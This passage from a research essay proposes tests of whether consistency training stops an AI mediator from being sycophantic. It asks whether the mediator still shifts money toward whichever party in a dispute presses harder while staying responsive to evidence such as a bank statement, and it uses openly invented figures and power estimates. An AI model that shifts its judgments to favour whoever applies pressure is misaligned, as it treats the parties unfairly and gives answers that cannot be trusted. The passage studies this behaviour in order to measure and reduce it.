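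The researchers would first check that the one-user training worked on new one-user questions. Then they would run the matched-pressure and mirror tests on disputes that none of the copies had seen. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the unchanged copy shifts £45 towards whoever presses and £80 in response to a bank statement that should shift it £100. The copy with one-user training could produce several results.

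| Shift towards the party who presses | Response to the bank statement | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| £15 | £80 | The training carries over |
| £45 | £80 | It does not carry over |
| −£20 | £80 | The model overcorrects and penalises whoever presses |
| £15 | £30 | The model has become less responsive to everything |

If individual proposals have a standard deviation of £60, detecting a fall in the shift from £45 to £30 takes about 125 independent pairs of runs per copy. Detecting a fall of £10 would take about 280. The most important comparison is between the copy with one-user consistency training and the copy trained on disputes. If only the copy trained on disputes improves, developers will need training examples with two parties.

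The tests should measure stated demands, repetition and bare complaints separately, because Chen and colleagues' results suggest that training might fix one and not another. They should also include some disputes where the evidence is clear and some where it isn't. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting changed answers mixes up how strongly a claim influences a model with how firmly the model held its answer, and that the later stages of training mostly affect the second. A trained mediator might therefore look steady only because it has become surer of £500 in the clear cases. It could still follow Rowan about the carpet, and a single average would not show this.
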